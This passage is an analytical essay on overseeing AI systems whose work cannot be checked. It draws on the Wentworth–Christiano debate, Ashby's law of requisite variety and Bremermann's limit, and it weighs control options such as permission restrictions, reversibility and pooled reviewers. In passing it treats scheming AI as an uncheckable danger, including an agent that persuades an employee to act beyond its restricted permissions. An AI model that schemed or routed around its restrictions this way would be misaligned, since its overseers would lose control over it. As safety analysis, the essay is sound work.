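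Wentworth replies that the everyday examples tolerate mistakes. He says reviewers find papers easy to review because they don't have to catch every mistake, and few would feel competent if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that penalty either.

Some readers objected that Wentworth had changed the claim. "Checking is easier than producing" is a comparison, and it can be true even when checking is very hard. If a plan takes 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, but an overseer with 100 hours still can't check it. The comparison helps her decide whether to delegate the plan or write it herself, but it doesn't show that she can delegate it safely.

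In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that finding true statements about a program is, in a formal sense, harder than checking supplied ones. They also prove a form of Rice's theorem that covers both tasks, so checking has limits too.

Wentworth's best point is that if an AI system is safe only when it has a certain property, and nobody can check that property, then successfully checking everything else isn't enough. This holds even if most things are easy to check. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it will build another AI system. Christiano's best point is that nobody has to accept a system whose safety is unclear. Both can be right, and then the outcome depends on whether people can keep refusing such systems without losing too much. According to a comment on Wentworth's post, Christiano withdrew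 from public discussion of AI safety after he joined the US government, so his present view may differ.

### Why counting variety can mislead

The word "match" in step 4 implies that somebody can count the AI system's variety and the overseer's. In *The Value of being Unmanageable*, the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville argues that systems quickly become transcomputable, meaning that dealing with all their states would take more computation than matter can perform. He argues that such systems are uncontrollable, which he thought could be good because unmanageable systems can make people more creative.

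This argument rests on a physical limit. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit*, no material system can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. A computer as heavy as the Earth that had run for the planet's whole history could therefore have processed about 10⁹² bits. A panel of 400 lights, each on or off, has about 10¹²⁰ patterns, far more than that computer could have checked one by one.

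Yet anyone can control the panel. One master switch can darken the room, and a person can set any particular pattern in at most 400 moves by switching the lights one at a time. Fischer (2019), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, challenges Glanville's claim that even modest processes of learning and design exceed the planet's computing capacity. He keeps Glanville's advice not to seek strict control over such processes, but for ethical rather than numerical reasons.

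The overseer's variety is just as easy to miscount. One operator with a ten-position dial has 10 responses, but three operators with one dial each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If each combination has a different effect, the three operators have as many responses as the control room has faults. Even with that many responses, they still need to know which combination suits which fault.

### What an overseer can do without checking

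Ashby's bound, corrected for repeated outcomes, is r/(kc), where r is the number of disturbances, c is the number of responses and k is how often an outcome repeats in a column. The objection is mainly about c. An overseer who can't check the work may still be able to reduce r or increase k.

Suppose the control room's 1,000 faults are 1,000 kinds of harmful action an AI agent could take, and the overseer has 10 responses. If she restricts the agent's permissions so that only 50 of those actions remain possible, the minimum number of outcomes falls from 100 (6.6 bits) to 5 (2.3 bits), even though she is no more capable than before and hasn't checked any outputs.

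**Restricting what the system may do** makes it less useful, which Chin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company can prevent some misbehaviour by forbidding its drivers to leave their routes, but then a driver can't go around a closed road. Restrictions are harder to apply to research, because people usually need freedom to solve complex problems well. The restriction also has to actually remove the dangerous actions. An agent that can only write messages to one employee may still persuade that employee to do the other 950 things. Competition makes restrictions harder to keep whenever a rival's less restricted agent does more work.

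**Withholding the task** from AI systems removes their harmful actions altogether, but somebody may still have to do it. If people rank the grant proposals themselves, they have no correct answers to check against either, and two panels would probably choose mostly different winners. Withholding makes the most sense when the AI system could do much more damage than a person, or when nobody needs to do the task at all. It does more harm when the task is urgent. For example, each year without a gene drive is another year of malaria deaths that it might have prevented. For alignment research, Carlsmith considers relying on human labour alone during a long pause in AI development, but thinks it unwise to count on such a pause.

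**Requiring reversibility** increases k, because many different mistakes then end in the same outcome, a return to the previous state. A hospital could let an AI system redesign its staff rota and keep the old one ready for a month. Nobody has to judge the new rota in advance, but someone has to notice any harm in time. If the new rota slowly exhausts the nurses and nobody notices for a year, the hospital can restore the old one but can't easily get back the nurses who resigned. Keeping an old system ready also costs money that competitors may not be willing to spend, and an emergency may leave no time to introduce a change gradually.

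**Accepting a coarser goal** also increases k, because more outcomes count as good enough. Instead of trying to find the best five proposals, the foundation could have reviewers reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots among the rest. Suppose five of the forty proposals are outstanding and reviewers can safely reject twenty others. Five grants drawn from the remaining twenty would include 1.25 outstanding proposals on average, compared with about 0.6 from a lottery among all forty and five from a perfect ranking. The foundation gives up most of the possible benefit to avoid relying on a ranking that nobody can check. A coarser goal doesn't help if even the minimum acceptable result can't be checked, which may be true of "the system isn't scheming". It is also not an option when competition means that only the best result counts.

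Pooling many overseers' weak verdicts can produce a strong one. If about 270 people each accept 90% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones, and they judge independently, the number of approvals distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones about 99% of the time. But if their mistakes have a correlation of just 0.1, the 270 people do no better than fewer than ten independent judges, who would be right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding more people never makes the panel better than ten independent judges. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* mentions the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to pool their judgments, but predicts that such measures will be insufficient because human judgment is limited. Large panels are also slow and expensive, so they are among the first options lost when a decision is urgent.

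**Relying on training that generalises** means training an AI system on tasks people can check and hoping that it behaves as well on tasks they can't. This is hard to confirm. The same paper gives the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design good ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may teach the model little about honesty.

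Researchers could test for this kind of transfer on research completed after a model's training data ends, where the answers exist but the model hasn't seen them. If good behaviour carried over to all of 20 randomly chosen kinds of task, the calculation for clean trials would give 95% confidence only that it fails to carry over to fewer than about 14% of kinds. In practice the sample wouldn't be random, because researchers could include only tasks whose answers they could eventually learn. Relying on transfer sacrifices the least speed and usefulness, so it is the option most likely to remain under competitive pressure.

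An overseer can combine these options, and for most uncheckable tasks some combination seems good enough. The hardest case is probably a developer deciding whether to hand its alignment research to a new system while a rival is a few months behind. The developer would lose its lead if it withheld the work or restricted the system. If the system is scheming, the decision may be impossible to reverse, and no coarser goal would be enough. The available reviewers share many assumptions, and it is unclear whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to this research. The objection applies almost in full here, but much of its force comes from the pressure to stay ahead of the rival. An agreement that gave both developers another two years would restore several of the options without making any overseer more capable.
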